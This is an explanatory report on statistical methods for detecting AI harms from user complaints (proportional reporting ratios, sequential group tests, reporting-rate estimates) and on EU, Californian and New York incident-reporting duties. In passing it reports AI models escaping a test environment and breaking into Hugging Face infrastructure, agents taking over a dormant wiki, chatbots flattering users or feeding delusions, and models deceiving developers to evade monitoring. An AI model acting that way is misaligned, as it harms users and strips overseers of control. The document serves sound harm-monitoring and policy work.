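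Many cases had waited a long time before an investigation began. The auditors looked at 182 possible defects under review in September 2021 and found that 74 had no priority score, including some that involved alleged fires and fuel leaks. They followed the two highest-priority cases in each of five divisions. More than eight months later, NHTSA was still reviewing five of the ten without having opened an investigation, and three of those five had a red risk score. Cases with a red score go to senior managers, but NHTSA's procedures do not require the managers to investigate them.

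Media attention could also bring a case to the weekly meeting, because staff could refer any topic of "high interest" and the agency had not defined the term. That flexibility can be useful, as the Waymo case later showed, but it can also lead staff to prioritise a well-publicised fault over a more dangerous one.

The auditors also found weaknesses in NHTSA's informal talks with manufacturers. In one case NHTSA decided not to investigate because it expected the manufacturer to act soon. When the agency checked four months later, the manufacturer had done nothing and could not remember the discussion. NHTSA agreed to document the outcomes of such talks and accepted a recommendation to set specific guidance on when to open an investigation.

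## Statistical tests that turn complaints into evidence

NHTSA can divide complaints by the number of cars on the road. Drug regulators often don't know how many people have taken a medicine, so they compare complaints about it with complaints about other medicines. Outsiders studying AI systems have a similar problem because developers seldom publish how many people use each version of a model.

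### The proportional reporting ratio

The usual measure in drug safety is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, worked with the UK's Yellow Card database of suspected drug reactions, where they compared finding an unknown hazard to looking for a needle in a haystack. The ratio is:

PRR = a harm's share of all complaints about one product ÷ its share of all complaints about the others

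Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sorts its complaints by model version and by whether they mention delusions.

| | Mention delusions | Other complaints | Total | Share mentioning delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 970 | 1,000 | 3% |
| All other versions | 40 | 3,960 | 4,000 | 1% |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 3% ÷ 1%, or 3. A common threshold for a signal, from Evans and colleagues, is a PRR of at least 2, at least three cases and a chi-squared value of at least 4.

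Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what one would expect if the version made no difference. Delusions appear in 70 of the 5,000 complaints, or 1.4%, so one would expect 14 such complaints about the new version and 56 about the others. Each of the four counts in the table is 16 away from its expected value. The analyst squares each gap, divides it by the expected count and adds the results:

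χ² = 16²/14 + 16²/56 + 16²/986 + 16²/3,944 = 23.2

A chi-squared value of 4 or more arises by chance about 1 time in 22, and a value as high as 23 almost never does. The test helps screen out high PRRs that rest on only a few complaints. If the new version had received only 100 complaints, 3 of them about delusions, the PRR would still be 3, but chi-squared would be 3.8, just below the threshold of 4.

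A European Medicines Agency study used a different threshold, requiring three or more reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. The interval in the example runs from about 1.9 to 4.8, so it would pass. *Choosing thresholds for statistical signal detection with the proportional reporting ratio* points out that changing the threshold affects both how many real problems an agency catches and how many false alarms its staff must read.

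More comparisons also produce more false alarms. A developer with 20 model versions and 50 complaint categories has 1,000 pairs to check, and about 45 would reach a chi-squared of 4 by chance, though some would fail the other two conditions. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*, a study of antibiotics in a Japanese database, uses the common threshold but adds the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This makes the test stricter as the number of pairs grows, so on average no more than about 5% of the flagged pairs are false alarms.

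### Why the ratio needs no denominator, and how it can fail

The PRR doesn't require the number of users because it compares shares of complaints. If twice as many people use the new version, complaints of every kind about it should roughly double, so each kind's share stays about the same. A redesign that makes all complaints easier to file has the same effect. The table shows how other changes affect the example, assuming that delusions stay at 1% of complaints about the other versions.

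| What changes for the new version | Delusion complaints | All complaints | Share | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 1,000 | 3% | 3 |
| The number of users doubles | 60 | 2,000 | 3% | 3 |
| The developer fixes a billing fault | 30 | 500 | 6% | 6 |
| An outage brings 2,000 more complaints | 30 | 3,000 | 1% | 1 |

In the last two rows, the PRR doubles or the signal disappears, even though the same 30 people complained of delusions. For reasons like this, *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns against using these ratios to infer causes, estimate how common a harm is or rank products by risk. A PRR of 3 does not mean that users of the new version are three times as likely to develop delusions.

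Stimulated reporting can also distort the ratio. A news story about chatbots and delusions might raise the share of complaints about delusions for every version and leave the PRR about the same. But a story about delusions in users of one version would probably raise that version's PRR, as television coverage of one brand of antidepressant in New Zealand would have raised that brand's.

A large number of other complaints can hide a signal, an effect analysts call masking. This seems to have happened in the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US database of suspected vaccine reactions. *Temporal and disproportionality analysis of vaccine-associated Guillain-Barré syndrome* searched 21 years of VAERS reports for vaccines linked to this nerve disorder and required four statistical methods to agree. No COVID-19 vaccine met all four thresholds. Johnson & Johnson's came closest,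 with a reporting odds ratio (a close relative of the PRR) of 1.66. The paper attributes the weak result to the enormous number of other reports about COVID-19 vaccines, and notes that such dilution can occur even when active surveillance, which does not wait for people to report, has already found a raised risk.

A narrower comparison can reduce masking. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* tried comparing four drugs only with others used in the same area of medicine. A chatbot developer could similarly exclude complaints about billing and outages and compare only those about what the model said. But a comparison that is too narrow can hide a problem. If an analyst compares a companion chatbot only with other companion chatbots, and all of them reinforce users' delusions equally often, the PRR will be 1.

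### Finding a group harmed more than others

A PRR compares products, but a fault may mainly affect some of one product's users. In their proposal for public reporting systems, Dai and colleagues imagine an AI note-taking tool for doctors that repeatedly makes errors about pregnancy complications. The total number of complaints might look unremarkable even if a disproportionate share came from one kind of appointment.

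*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether any group is over-represented in reports. For each group, the test compares its share of all reports, μ, with its share of all users, μ⁰. It raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that μ is more than β times μ⁰, where β is the amount of over-representation that the analyst decides would matter.

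Suppose a chatbot has a million users, 200,000 of them under 25, and receives 1,000 complaints, 350 of them from people under 25. This group makes up 20% of users and files 35% of complaints, so it is over-represented by a factor of 1.75. They may suffer more harm, or they may just complain more.

To separate these explanations, the researchers define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the number of reports divided by the number of harms. It includes false reports, so it combines the true and false reporting rates in the earlier formula for expected complaints. The argument then takes four steps:

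1. The group's over-representation, μ ÷ μ⁰, equals its reports per member divided by the average number of reports per user. In the example, that is 0.175% ÷ 0.1% = 1.75.
2. Reports per person equal harms per person multiplied by ρ, both for the group and for all users.
3. Over-representation therefore equals the group's relative risk (its rate of harm divided by the average rate) multiplied by the group's ρ divided by the average ρ.
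4. If over-representation is at least β, and the group's ρ is at most b times the average, the relative risk must be at least β ÷ b.

If people under 25 file at most 25% more reports per harm than the average user, b is 1.25 and their relative risk is at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25, or 1.4, which means they experience the harm at least 40% more often than the average user. But if b could be as high as 1.75, the bound falls to 1, and the complaints are no longer evidence that young users experience the harm more often.

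False reports can also make a disparity look smaller. The imaginary chatbot with 2 million users harms 1,000 people a week and receives 20 true complaints and 20 false ones. Suppose a group with a tenth of the users has three times the average rate of harm, and everyone has the same chance of reporting. The group would include 300 of the harmed users and send 6 true complaints and about 2 false ones. Its 8 complaints would be 20% of the 40, which is only twice its share of users, even though its risk is three times the average.

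An analyst who knows more about reporting can estimate the group's rate of harm directly:

rate of harm = (μ ÷ μ⁰ − F) ÷ (T − F)

T is the reporting rate among harmed members of the group and F is the rate of false reports among the others, each divided by the average reporting rate of all users. In the chatbot example, harmed users report at 1,000 times the average rate and unharmed users at half of it. The result is (2 − 0.5) ÷ (1,000 − 0.5), or 0.15%, which matches the 300 harmed users among the group's 200,000 members. In practice nobody knows T and F, and complaints alone aren't enough to determine them.

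### Testing after every report

An early warning system should check for a pattern whenever a report arrives, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look after all the data has been collected. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm in one look has about a 19% chance over ten evenly spaced looks. If the analyst keeps looking long enough, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

Dai and colleagues avoid this with what they call a betting-style test. Imagine an analyst who starts with $1 and bets before each report that it will come from a particular group. The odds would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of users. After each report, the analyst's money is multiplied by:

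1 + λ × (x − β × μ⁰)

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1. For a group with 10% of users, a β of 2 and a λ of 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the money by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group sends 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the analyst can expect no profit. If the group sends 40% of reports, the money typically grows to $290 after about 80 reports.

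The test records the logarithm of this money, W, and updates it after each report:

new W = old W + ln(1 + λ × (x − β × μ⁰))

The test raises an alarm when W reaches ln(number of groups ÷ α), where the analyst is willing to accept a chance of α that there will be at least one false alarm. With 29 groups and an α of 0.1, the threshold is ln(290), or about 5.67, which corresponds to $290.

Repeated checking is safe because of a mathematical result called Ville's inequality. Someone who starts with $1 and plays a game that is not in their favour has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching $290, however long they play. With 29 groups tested at this threshold, the chance of any false alarm is therefore at most 29 in 290, or 10%. The analyst must choose λ before seeing the next report. The researchers use an algorithm that raises λ after reports from the group and lowers it after other reports.

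Testing more groups costs little. Going from 29 groups to 115 raises the threshold for W only from 5.67 to 7.05.

The researchers compared this method with two versions of a simpler one, the sequential Z-test, which counts the reports from each group. After t reports, it raises an alarm if a group's count exceeds:

t × β × μ⁰ + C × √(2.07 × t × ln(number of groups × (2 + log₂ t)² ÷ α))

The first part is the largest count expected on average from a group over-represented by no more than β. The second part is a margin for chance, which grows more slowly than t. In the finite-sample version, C is 0.5, which is large enough to guarantee the limit on false alarms for any number of reports. The asymptotic version uses a smaller margin, especially for small groups, but its guarantee is only approximate and requires many reports. To avoid early mistakes, the researchers did not let the asymptotic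 version raise an alarm until a minimum number of reports had arrived.

### Heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination

Dai and colleagues ran the tests on VAERS reports of myocarditis, a kind of heart inflammation, in the order the database received them in 2021. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and set α to 0.1.

The researchers began with a β of 2 because they assumed that no group would file false reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. If a vaccine had caused no myocarditis in a group, all of that group's reports would be false. A group over-represented by more than a factor of 2 would therefore have to include some real cases.

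Each cell shows how many reports the test had seen, across all groups, when it flagged the group, and the date of the alarm.

| Group | β | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting-style test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men aged 18–29 | 2.0 | 34 (22 February) | 69 (28 March) | 61 (23 March) |
| Men aged 18–29 | 2.5 | 49 (10 March) | 74 (31 March) | 69 (28 March) |
| Men aged 18–29 | 3.0 | 70 (30 March) | 111 (20 April) | 80 (5 April) |
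| Boys aged 12–17 | 2.0 | 256 (10 May) | 530 (30 May) | 241 (8 May) |
| Boys aged 12–17 | 2.5 | 302 (15 May) | 546 (1 June) | 259 (11 May) |
| Boys aged 12–17 | 3.0 | 324 (18 May) | 612 (6 June) | 302 (15 May) |

Every test flagged young men first and boys later. The delay for boys makes sense because US regulators did not authorise a vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 until May. With β set to 2, the betting-style test identified a group after 61 reports that later studies confirmed was at the highest risk.

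To check that this result did not depend on the order of the reports, the researchers shuffled them 100 times and reran the tests with a β of 2. The asymptotic Z-test raised an alarm within the first 100 reports in all 100 runs, the betting-style test in about 80 and the finite-sample Z-test in about 20.

The researchers had an advantage in this experiment because they already knew to look for myocarditis. They suggest that case studies published by doctors in early 2021 could have prompted a database's staff to look for it too. People analyzing AI complaints might need a similar hint. *Move Fast and Mend Things* presents its automatic sorting of public posts as a "scouting mechanism" for new kinds of harm, and such sorting could suggest categories to test.

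The group shares were also estimates, because the government's vaccination figures covered age and sex separately. The researchers multiplied the two, which assumes the proportion of men was the same at every age. That is probably close enough for a disparity this large, but the error could matter for a smaller one.

### Simulated complaints about refused mortgages

The second experiment was harder because many of the simulated complaints were false. It used 2019 mortgage data that the news organisation The Markup had investigated. The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021) found that lenders were nearly twice as likely to refuse Black applicants as similarly qualified White ones.

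Dai and colleagues used data on conventional loans from three of the largest lenders and formed 115 groups of applicants by race, sex and age. They counted a person as harmed if a lender refused them a mortgage although their debts were low for their income. They looked for groups harmed at least 1.2 times as often as the average applicant.

Nobody had collected complaints from these applicants, so the researchers simulated the complaints. They assumed that only refused applicants would complain and tried three patterns of reporting. The last row shows how the highest report-to-incidence ratio of any group compares with the average.

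| Applicant's debts | Favourable pattern | Everyone reports | Unfavourable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy (a true complaint) | 90% report | 100% | 10% |
| Manageable | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Unmanageable | 30% | 100% | 70% |
| Struggling | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Highest ρ compared with the average | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

They ran each combination 100 times, with the complaints in random order and α again set to 0.1. The next table shows the average number of complaints before the first alarm, followed by the average relative risk of the group flagged first, which they could calculate from the full data.

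| β | Reporting pattern | Asymptotic Z-test | Finite-sample Z-test | Betting-style test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Favourable | 85 (1.62) | 2,002 (1.67) | 638 (1.70) |
| 1.2 | Everyone | 69 (1.59) | 1,546 (1.60) | 519 (1.65) |
| 1.2 | Unfavourable | 60 (1.50) | 1,065 (1.53) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | Favourable | 316 (1.69) | 4,306 (1.73) | 1,542 (1.77) |
| 1.4 | Everyone | 163 (1.62) | 3,214 (1.72) | 1,073 (1.72) |
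| 1.4 | Unfavourable | 95 (1.47) | 2,215 (1.66) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.6 | Favourable | 886 (1.68) | 11,755 (1.73) | 4,157 (1.82) |
| 1.6 | Everyone | 586 (1.69) | 7,410 (1.72) | 2,714 (1.75) |
| 1.6 | Unfavourable | 271 (1.05) | 4,668 (1.72) | 1,688 (1.71) |
| 1.8 | Favourable | 4,959 (1.74) | No alarm in any run | 16,425 (1.98), in 99 runs |
| 1.8 | Everyone | 2,703 (1.72) | 29,751 (1.73), in 76 runs | 9,977 (1.89) |
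| 1.8 | Unfavourable | 935 (1.58) | 14,072 (1.73) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The runs without an alarm had gone through 40,000 complaints. The relative risk of 1.05 is far below the other values for the asymptotic test and may be a misprint.

The betting-style test needed roughly a third as many complaints as the finite-sample Z-test, and the groups it flagged were harmed about as badly or worse. The asymptotic test was much faster but tended to flag groups with a somewhat lower risk. Raising β made every test far slower. When everyone reported, the betting-style test needed 519 complaints at a β of 1.2 and 9,977 at 1.8. The researchers therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it if alarms come quickly, which their method allows without invalidating the result.

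False complaints led to faster alarms, usually about groups that had suffered less. Even so, the groups flagged by the betting-style test in the unfavourable pattern had on average at least 1.65 times the typical risk. The bound of β ÷ b does not explain this success, because at a β of 1.8 it guarantees a relative risk of 1.2 only if b is no higher than 1.5, and one group's ratio was 2.7 times the average. Presumably, the groups that lenders often refused for other reasons were also those they often refused despite healthy finances, so even the false complaints helped identify the right groups. Complaints about another system might not do so.

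Finding a harmed group does not prove discrimination. The researchers' measure can rise because a group has more applicants with healthy debts. The Markup also did not have applicants' credit scores, which are missing from the public data. National Mortgage Professional's *New HMDA Data Shows Racial Disparities In Mortgage Lending Persist* (2022) reports that an economist at a US bank regulator found that accounting for more risk factors reduced the disparities but did not eliminate them.

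Courts may want more evidence than a disparity between groups. In August 2025, a federal court refused to let a lawsuit against the bank Wells Fargo proceed as a class action. The plaintiffs had focused on differences in refusal rates and had not shown that the bank caused them for the class as a whole, according to Cornerstone Research's *When Mortgage Data Cant Prove Discriminatory Lending* (2025). A test comparing complaints across groups would face the same objection, and its data would also come only from people who chose to complain.

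### Harm that the group test misses

The group test finds differences between groups, so it can't detect harm that affects every group equally. If an update makes a chatbot flatter every user, each group's share of complaints may stay the same while the number of people harmed grows tenfold.

Grouping people by something other than demographics can help. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping patients by the batch of medicine they received, which could reveal a manufacturing fault. An AI developer could group users by model version, server or app. This might have helped reveal Claude's routing error in 2025, if the developer had recorded which server handled each request. It would not help with an update that reached everyone at once.

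Unlike the PRR, the test also needs each group's share of users. A chatbot company may not know its users' ages, and is even less likely to know which of them have a history of psychosis. Errors in these shares change the result. If people under 25 make up 25% of the imaginary chatbot's users, not 20%, their over-representation falls from 1.75 to 1.4, and the lower bound on their relative risk falls from 1.4 to 1.12. Even correct shares can mislead if one group spends far more time with the chatbot than the others, because its members may then suffer more harm per person even if the chatbot treats them no differently.

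If two groups are over-represented among complaints by the same factor, the test will usually flag the larger one first. It might therefore take a long time to flag people with a rare illness, even if a chatbot treats them very badly.

The basic version of the test also assumes that reports are independent. An organised campaign violates that assumption, so fifty copies of one complaint would be counted as fifty pieces of evidence. An analyst would have to remove the copies before running the test.

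The hardest number to justify is b. An analyst can assume that no group files more than 25% more reports per harm than average, but can't test that assumption from the complaints alone. A group that suffers twice the average harm and reports it at the average rate files as many complaints as a group that suffers average harm and reports it at twice the average rate.

### Estimating unequal reporting

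Duplicate complaints can reveal how readily people report problems. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, studied requests to city services about problems such as fallen trees. They proved that an analyst who discards duplicates cannot tell a neighbourhood with few problems from one whose residents rarely report them.

With duplicates, the first report shows that a problem exists, and the later ones show how quickly people report a problem that is certainly there. The researchers start counting just after the first report and stop when the city inspects the problem, or after a set period. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

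reporting rate = number of further reports ÷ total time observed

Suppose 100 fallen trees in one neighbourhood receive 50 further reports over a combined 500 days. Each tree is reported at a rate of 0.1 reports a day, so the first report comes an average of 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10 days, after a tree falls. If 100 trees in another neighbourhood receive 50 further reports over a combined 1,500 days, the average wait is 30 days. The calculation doesn't require knowing when the trees fell or how many fell unnoticed.

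Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method to 223,416 requests about street trees in New York from 2017 to 2020. Their version accounted for the type of problem, the condition of the tree and the risk that inspectors recorded.

| Problem | Average wait for a first report in Manhattan | In Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard from a tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
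| Roots affecting a sewer or pavement | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

People reported dangerous trees much sooner than troublesome roots, which suggests the method measures something real. Within New York, people in some neighbourhoods reported similar problems three times as quickly as people in others. Reporting was faster where more residents were white, had degrees or had higher incomes. More than 900,000 reports from Chicago also showed large differences between neighbourhoods, although some of the links with income and race differed from those in New York.

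Delays in reporting added to the city's delays in responding. It typically dealt with the most dangerous tree problems within 2 days after they occurred in Manhattan, but took up to 14 days in Queens. Liu and colleagues suggest prioritising problems that have probably gone unreported longest and sending inspectors to neighbourhoods that report less. The New York parks department was considering both ideas.

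Differences this large make a b of 1.25 look optimistic, although b compares a group with the average, not with the slowest neighbourhood. People may also differ less in how they report problems with chatbots than with trees.

The duplicate method could work for some AI faults. Liu and colleagues mention software bugs on GitHub as a possible use, since many people can encounter the same bug and report it separately. After the first complaint about an outage, an AI developer could count further complaints from users of each language and divide by the number of affected users in that group. That would show which groups report most readily.

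The method does not work well for private problems. The researchers give bed bugs in a flat and food poisoning as examples, where the people affected are likely to talk to each other before anyone reports. A chatbot conversation that feeds a delusion is even more private, because usually only one person sees it. A developer could use reporting rates for outages to estimate b for psychological harm, but someone who readily reports a crash may be too ashamed to report a breakdown, or may not realise they are having one.

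For harms that are too private or diffuse for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that provide the systems. A survey could ask a random sample of each group whether they had suffered a particular harm and whether they had complained about it. The answers would give a direct but rough estimate of each group's reporting rate.

Even a survey would have difficulty detecting harm that people do not recognise. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children and found that every account came from someone other than the child, such as a journalist, a litigant or a regulator. It also warns that slow-building harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single reportable event. If no one reports a child's dependence, it is not counted in either side of a PRR or in any group's share of complaints.

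## Legal duties and shared channels for reporting harm

When a complaint points to serious harm, an AI company may have to tell a regulator within days. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that impose this duty. It usually begins when a company knows of or suspects an incident, but the laws do not specify how many complaints, or which ones, are grounds for suspicion. Researchers have proposed shared channels that would take complaints from anyone, and some proposals include searching those complaints for patterns.

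### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has its most detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must report every serious incident to a national authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) quotes the Act's definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

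- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The deadlines, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, depend on the type of harm.

| What happened | Latest time to report after becoming aware |
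|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" that harms people's shared interests in several countries | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider must report harm as soon as it establishes that its system probably contributed to it, even if the deadline is later. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects that the system contributed. It can send an incomplete report first. It then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem, but it must tell the authority before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

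The Commission's draft counts a serious psychological illness as harm to health if it stops someone from managing daily life. It also covers indirect harm, such as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then makes the wrong diagnosis. It excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected mistakes. A company could try to blame a user's delusion on how the user treated the chatbot, but long, personal conversations are to be expected.

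Two other articles of the Act are relevant to complaints. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale, following a written plan. Article 85 lets anyone who believes someone has broken the Act complain to the responsible authority. The complaint must allege a breach of the law, but a person whose relative was harmed may not know which rule applies.

### Which EU duties apply now

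Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026, but it may not yet apply to any system. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set requirements for them. Under the amending regulation (available on EUR-Lex), those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as lifts and toys. The amendment did not postpone Article 73, but until the definition applies, a provider could argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

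Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, already have a separate duty. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires these companies to track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The EU began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

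Article 55 sets no fixed deadlines, but the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, does. Signatories must report an incident within 2 to 15 days, send updates every four weeks until they resolve it, and file a final report within 60 days after that (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The 2-day limit applies if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, or if the company reasonably suspects that it has (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). The limit for serious cybersecurity breaches is 5 days (BCLP, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

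The Code deals with complaints more directly than the Act does. Signatories must give users and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents, and must look for incidents in news stories, research papers and databases. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Code also covers near misses, which the Act never mentions. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and reassess their safety rules if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. A complaint about a near miss could therefore matter even if the company does not have to report it.

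The July amendment gave the AI Office sole responsibility for enforcing the Act for ChatGPT, Claude and most other systems whose developer also made the underlying model. The Office can use its powers after receiving an Article 85 complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. A national authority with good reason to suspect a breach can also ask the Office to act, and the Office then has up to four months to decide whether to do so.

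OpenAI told the AI Office about at least two events in 2026, neither of which is known to have started with a user's complaint. In July, its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may not be reportable. In the other event, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Commission confirmed in September that it had received a serious incident report but did not disclose when the report arrived or which article it came under.

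Hennis doubts that the wiki case met the Act's definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped working. Companies may report such borderline cases more readily because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. By November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

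### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, applies to developers of the most advanced, or "frontier", models. It defines a critical safety incident as any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
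- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

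Most of the harm people have complained about would fall outside this definition. Allan Brooks suffered no bodily injury, and a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not count as a loss of control. The EU's definition is broader because it includes serious harm to a single person's health.

*Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the law requires the form to ask for the date, a short description, why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model. An ordinary user would struggle to explain why an event meets the legal definition, and few outsiders could know about internal use, so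 the portal seems better suited to employees and researchers than to users such as worried parents.

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, creates a similar duty but gives developers only 72 hours to report.

There are few public figures on how many reports these systems receive. California's emergency office must send the legislature its first annual report by 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. That report will cover incidents the office has reviewed, so it may not show how many people tried to report something that did not qualify.

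### When a company must suspect an incident

The EU deadlines run from the day a company "becomes aware" of a serious incident, but the Commission's draft guidance does not define that phrase or mention users' complaints. Suppose a complaint about a user's breakdown reaches a helpdesk on 1 June, a support worker recognises on 10 June that it is serious, and an investigator concludes on 1 July that the chatbot probably contributed. A 15-day limit would end on 16 June, 25 June or 16 July, depending on which of these events counts as becoming aware.

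If awareness requires an investigator's confirmation, a company can avoid the duty to report by never investigating. Brooks's complaint shows how this could happen. A support worker acknowledged a critical failure, but the helpdesk did not escalate the case. US car makers have less opportunity to avoid reporting this way, because they must report a safety defect within five working days of when they know or should know of it. A similar rule for AI would encourage companies to read their complaints, although courts would have to decide what a company should have noticed.

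Some reportable harms are visible only across many complaints. The Commission's draft limits reports about fundamental rights to large-scale interference, such as a recruitment system that excludes women. One rejected applicant's complaint can't show that a system does this. The provider might find the pattern by comparing complaints, but the reporting duty doesn't specify how many similar complaints should start an investigation.

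In its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that companies give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal decisions, and use that feedback when they evaluate the system. NIST also recommends that companies' plans for monitoring a system after release include ways to collect and evaluate user feedback. The framework does not set a threshold for escalation. A 2023 Chinese regulation that Wei and Heim describe requires providers of generative AI to create channels for users to report problems, but a channel alone does not ensure that anyone recognises a serious report.

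Lawmakers have good reason not to set a single complaint threshold for all AI systems, because ten complaints are a much stronger warning about a hospital tool with 500 users than about a chatbot with 800 million. NHTSA does not use a single threshold either. But a law could require each company to set its own thresholds, write them down and show the regulator what it did when complaints exceeded them.

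### One form for many recipients

Models from several companies may share a flaw, but a complaint to one company does not normally reach the others. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that a researcher could need a day or more to send the same report to a dozen organisations. To avoid this, they and their colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source website where anyone can report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system.

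Both ChatGPT and xAI's Grok have falsely promised users human help. A shared reporting system could alert other developers to flaws like this. A report about ChatGPT might have prompted xAI to check whether Grok did the same.

The form has eight steps. The first few questions classify the report, so users do not need to know whether their problem counts as a vulnerability or an incident. Later questions appear only if they are relevant. Six fields are required, and users can fill in up to 30 to give developers more detail. If the problem involves child sexual abuse material, the website directs users to the proper authorities and does not accept the material.

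At the end, the FLARE-AI website suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report. The user chooses among them and can download a copy in a format that other organisations' software can read. When FLARE-AI launched on 1 July 2026, it was still a demonstration and delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. For the rest, it listed where the report should go.

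The FLARE-AI team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and presented its paper at ICML, a machine learning conference. The paper's comparison of 12 reporting systems showed that channels were hard to find, used incompatible categories and seldom shared information. Even experienced researchers often did not know where to report a flaw, and many posted jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) on social media instead.

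Zhu and colleagues' announcement includes no figures for reports received or flaws fixed, so it is too early to judge whether FLARE-AI works. The tool may also suit researchers better than people in distress. Someone whose husband believes a chatbot is conscious would first have to learn that the tool exists, and might go straight to customer support instead.

### Looking for patterns across reports

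Even when a report reaches the right people, they cannot tell from it alone whether others have had the same experience. Dai and colleagues propose "aggregated individual reporting" to address this. People report specific experiences with a particular AI system, and an organisation combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves. The organisation acts when it finds certain patterns. A database of news stories about all kinds of AI would not qualify, and neither would a scheme that fixes bugs one at a time.

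Dai and colleagues sketch how this could work for different systems:

| AI system | Who collects reports | Pattern that leads to action | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that writes doctors' notes | A hospital that uses it | Repeated errors about medicines that patients must take on a schedule | Tell the supplier and give doctors guidance |
| A bank's loan algorithm | A nonprofit organisation | The algorithm refuses financially healthy Black applicants more often | Gather evidence, for example for a discrimination case |
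| ChatGPT | OpenAI | A new model flatters users dangerously and on a wide scale | Restore the previous model and examine why tests missed it |

The third column covers the step that reporting laws leave out. The table has no numbers, so an organisation would still need to decide how many errors count as repeated, or how many flattered users make a wide-scale problem.

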